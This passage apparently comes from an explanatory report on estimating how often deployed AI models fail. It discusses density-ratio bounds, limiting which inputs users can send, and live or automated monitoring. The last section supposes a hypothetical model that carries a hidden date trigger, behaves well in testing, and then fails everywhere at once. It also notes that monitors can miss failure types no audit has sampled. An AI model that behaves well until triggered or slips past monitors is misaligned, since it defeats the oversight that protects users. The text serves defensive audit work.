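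The density ratio bound shows how accurate the estimator would have to be. Suppose the auditor can argue that no input is more than a trillion times as likely in use as under her wide distribution. Then Γ = 10^12, and to claim a failure rate below 1% in use, she needs one below 10^−14 under the wide distribution. No sample could show that, but a reliable estimate from the weights could. She would still have to include the inputs that matter and justify the factor of a trillion, but she would no longer have to predict how often each input occurs.

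A wide distribution also includes many nonsense inputs, on which a model may behave oddly by accident. Wu and Hilton note that the definition of catastrophe would have to be very strict to avoid false alarms. Such a strict definition suits a search for deliberate sabotage better than an estimate of how often an assistant gets a dose wrong.

### Restricting what users can send

The developer can permit fewer inputs instead of describing every possible one. If the triage tool accepts only the 20 answers, a program can check all million combinations, and hidden blocks are no longer a problem. Less drastically, the developer can limit the length of conversations or allow only certain topics. DNV's cruise control follows this approach, since the test covers a limited set of starting conditions, such as the distance to the car ahead. Failures near the edge of that set suggest that somewhat stricter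 limits would prevent many of them.

The developer has to enforce the restriction on everything that affects the system's behavior. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions has more than 2^20 possible inputs if the model also receives the date, the patient's notes or the results of a web search. If a filter enforces the restriction, its mistakes let other inputs through, and the auditor has to bound how often that happens. Users also lose whatever the restriction forbids, which may be most of what makes a chat assistant useful.

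### Monitoring the system in use

Deployment includes inputs and cues that a test may lack. In the trigger example, 300 random conversations from live use would contain about 30 triggers, while 300 tests would most likely contain none. Srivastava lists monitoring in deployment among the safeguards to add when testing from outside can't establish whether a model is safe.

A periodic live audit is slow to find rare failures. If the auditor reads 299 of 100,000 conversations, about 334 harmful ones occur, on average, for every harmful one she reads. An automated monitor can check every reply, and it can also prevent harm if it runs before the user sees the reply. Suppose an audit shows that fewer than 1% of replies are harmful, and the monitor misses at most 32% of those, the upper limit estimated for the grader that caught 40 of 50 known failures. Then fewer than 0.32% of replies are harmful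 and still reach users. But the 50 known failures came from earlier audits and incidents, so the monitor may also miss kinds of failure that no audit has sampled.

Monitoring also gives no warning before the trigger appears. The 2032 model would have a perfect record through the end of 2031, and then every copy could fail on the same day. The developer would need a way to block the model's actions or shut it down before the damage was done.
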